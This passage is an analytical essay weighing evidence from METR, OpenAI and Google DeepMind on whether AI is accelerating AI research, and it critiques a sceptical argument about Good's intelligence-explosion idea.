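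To estimate the pace of progress, METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report that outsiders can examine mainly one number, the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

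That number depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the present speed-up look too large.

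dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. The jump would be a small discontinuity, while steeper growth would be expected if AI were helping with the research. The jump alone could explain the public models, but the unreleased models keep improving faster than the old trend, which is the reason to believe that growth has become steeper.

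METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff reported much larger gains, rating themselves in informal polls as about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they can be roughly consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% alone, the total would go only twice as fast. Even infinitely fast help with the 55% would raise this to only 2.2 times, so most further gains would have to come from the work that people still do.

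The main question is how soon AI takes over that part. METR saw no important bottleneck likely to limit progress within 12 months, though its opinion on this had changed several times as it learned more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concludes that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR was more guarded. According to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but thought that the pace could accelerate further by default.

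A single doubling in the pace of progress can't show whether the pace will keep doubling, because the first year looks the same either way. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubles again in the second year and again in the third, the total will be fourteen years' worth (2 + 4 + 8).

OpenAI instead measured the share of real research tasks that its agents finish without help. *Research acceleration* (2026) puts it at 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents finished a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter tasks in March. Results vary widely around the average. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)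 and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give further figures.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Share that agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
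| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over. The core ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), the researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher said it had supplied key insights.

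So far the extra agent work has had a modest effect on results. By October each researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, 11 times as many as in May. Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times Epoch's long-run rate. Either the benefit has not arrived yet, or much of the agents' work goes into tasks that were not limiting progress.

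In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He points out that agents inside OpenAI and Google manage far shorter tasks than METR's benchmark implies. He also notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam is right that the agents manage shorter tasks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is far from the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released eight months earlier, and real work is messier than a task with a clear pass mark. The slower growth is less certain, because four months is a short period and researchers kept changing what they delegated.

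In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, saying that its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

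The two statements can be reconciled with some effort. A company can release models more often without improving them any faster. AI help could also be a major factor even though the trend is straight, if it is all that keeps progress from slowing as the research gets harder. Or the October figures may already have been out of date. But an executive's praise for his company's methods in an interview is weaker evidence than a published measurement, so the October report should carry more weight until Google releases newer numbers.

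The results from the three companies are moderate evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Suppose METR's result was 60% likely if this speedup has begun and 20% likely if it hasn't, given how much the estimate depends on method. Suppose also that the weak results at OpenAI and Google were 30% likely if it has begun, since rivals with similar tools should benefit too, and 60% likely if it hasn't. The likelihood ratios are 3 and 0.5, which multiply to 1.5 and would raise a 50% probability to 60%. Someone who thinks Anthropic is further along would discount the other companies' results and end up nearer 75%.

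This favours the view that AI speeds up AI research over the view that progress continues at its old rate. It counts only slightly against Byrnes, because he expected language models to be helpful tools for researchers, and most of the reported help is still of that kind.

### Sixty years without an explosion

Some sceptics think the long absence of explosive growth is strong evidence against a sudden takeoff. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design a better one, and so on in a runaway process. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that nobody has observed such a process in the sixty years since. According to El Louadi, attempts to build self-improving systems gained a little and then stalled, people invented every important new design, and performance has followed smooth mathematical laws as companies added computing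 power and data. He concludes that the continued absence of such a process calls for a Bayesian update towards scepticism.

How large that update should be depends on when a runaway process was supposed to start. Someone in 1965 who gave it a 50% chance of starting within a century, with every year equally likely, should put the chance of it starting by 2065 at 29% after sixty years in which it didn't. Someone who also began at 50% but thought the process could start only once AI could do research, which was hardly true before 2025, should not change their estimate. Good's argument was of this second kind, since it was about a machine that could outdo human engineers.

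El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns is weak. He compares yearly research spending, which grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But leading models already scored close to 90% on that exam in 2024, so the gains had to shrink. Progress over the same years would look explosive on another benchmark, FrontierMath. His graph of smooth progress is even weaker evidence, because he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law instead of plotting measured results. A curve made that way would be smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself.

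His better argument is that people invented all the major designs, which is still mostly true a year later. He also proposed a fair test. If AI were driving its own progress, each improvement should need less human and computational effort. Anthropic's pace of progress has since roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is the kind of result he said nobody had seen. That result does not yet pass his test, because the agents doing the extra work use a lot of computing power themselves. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.
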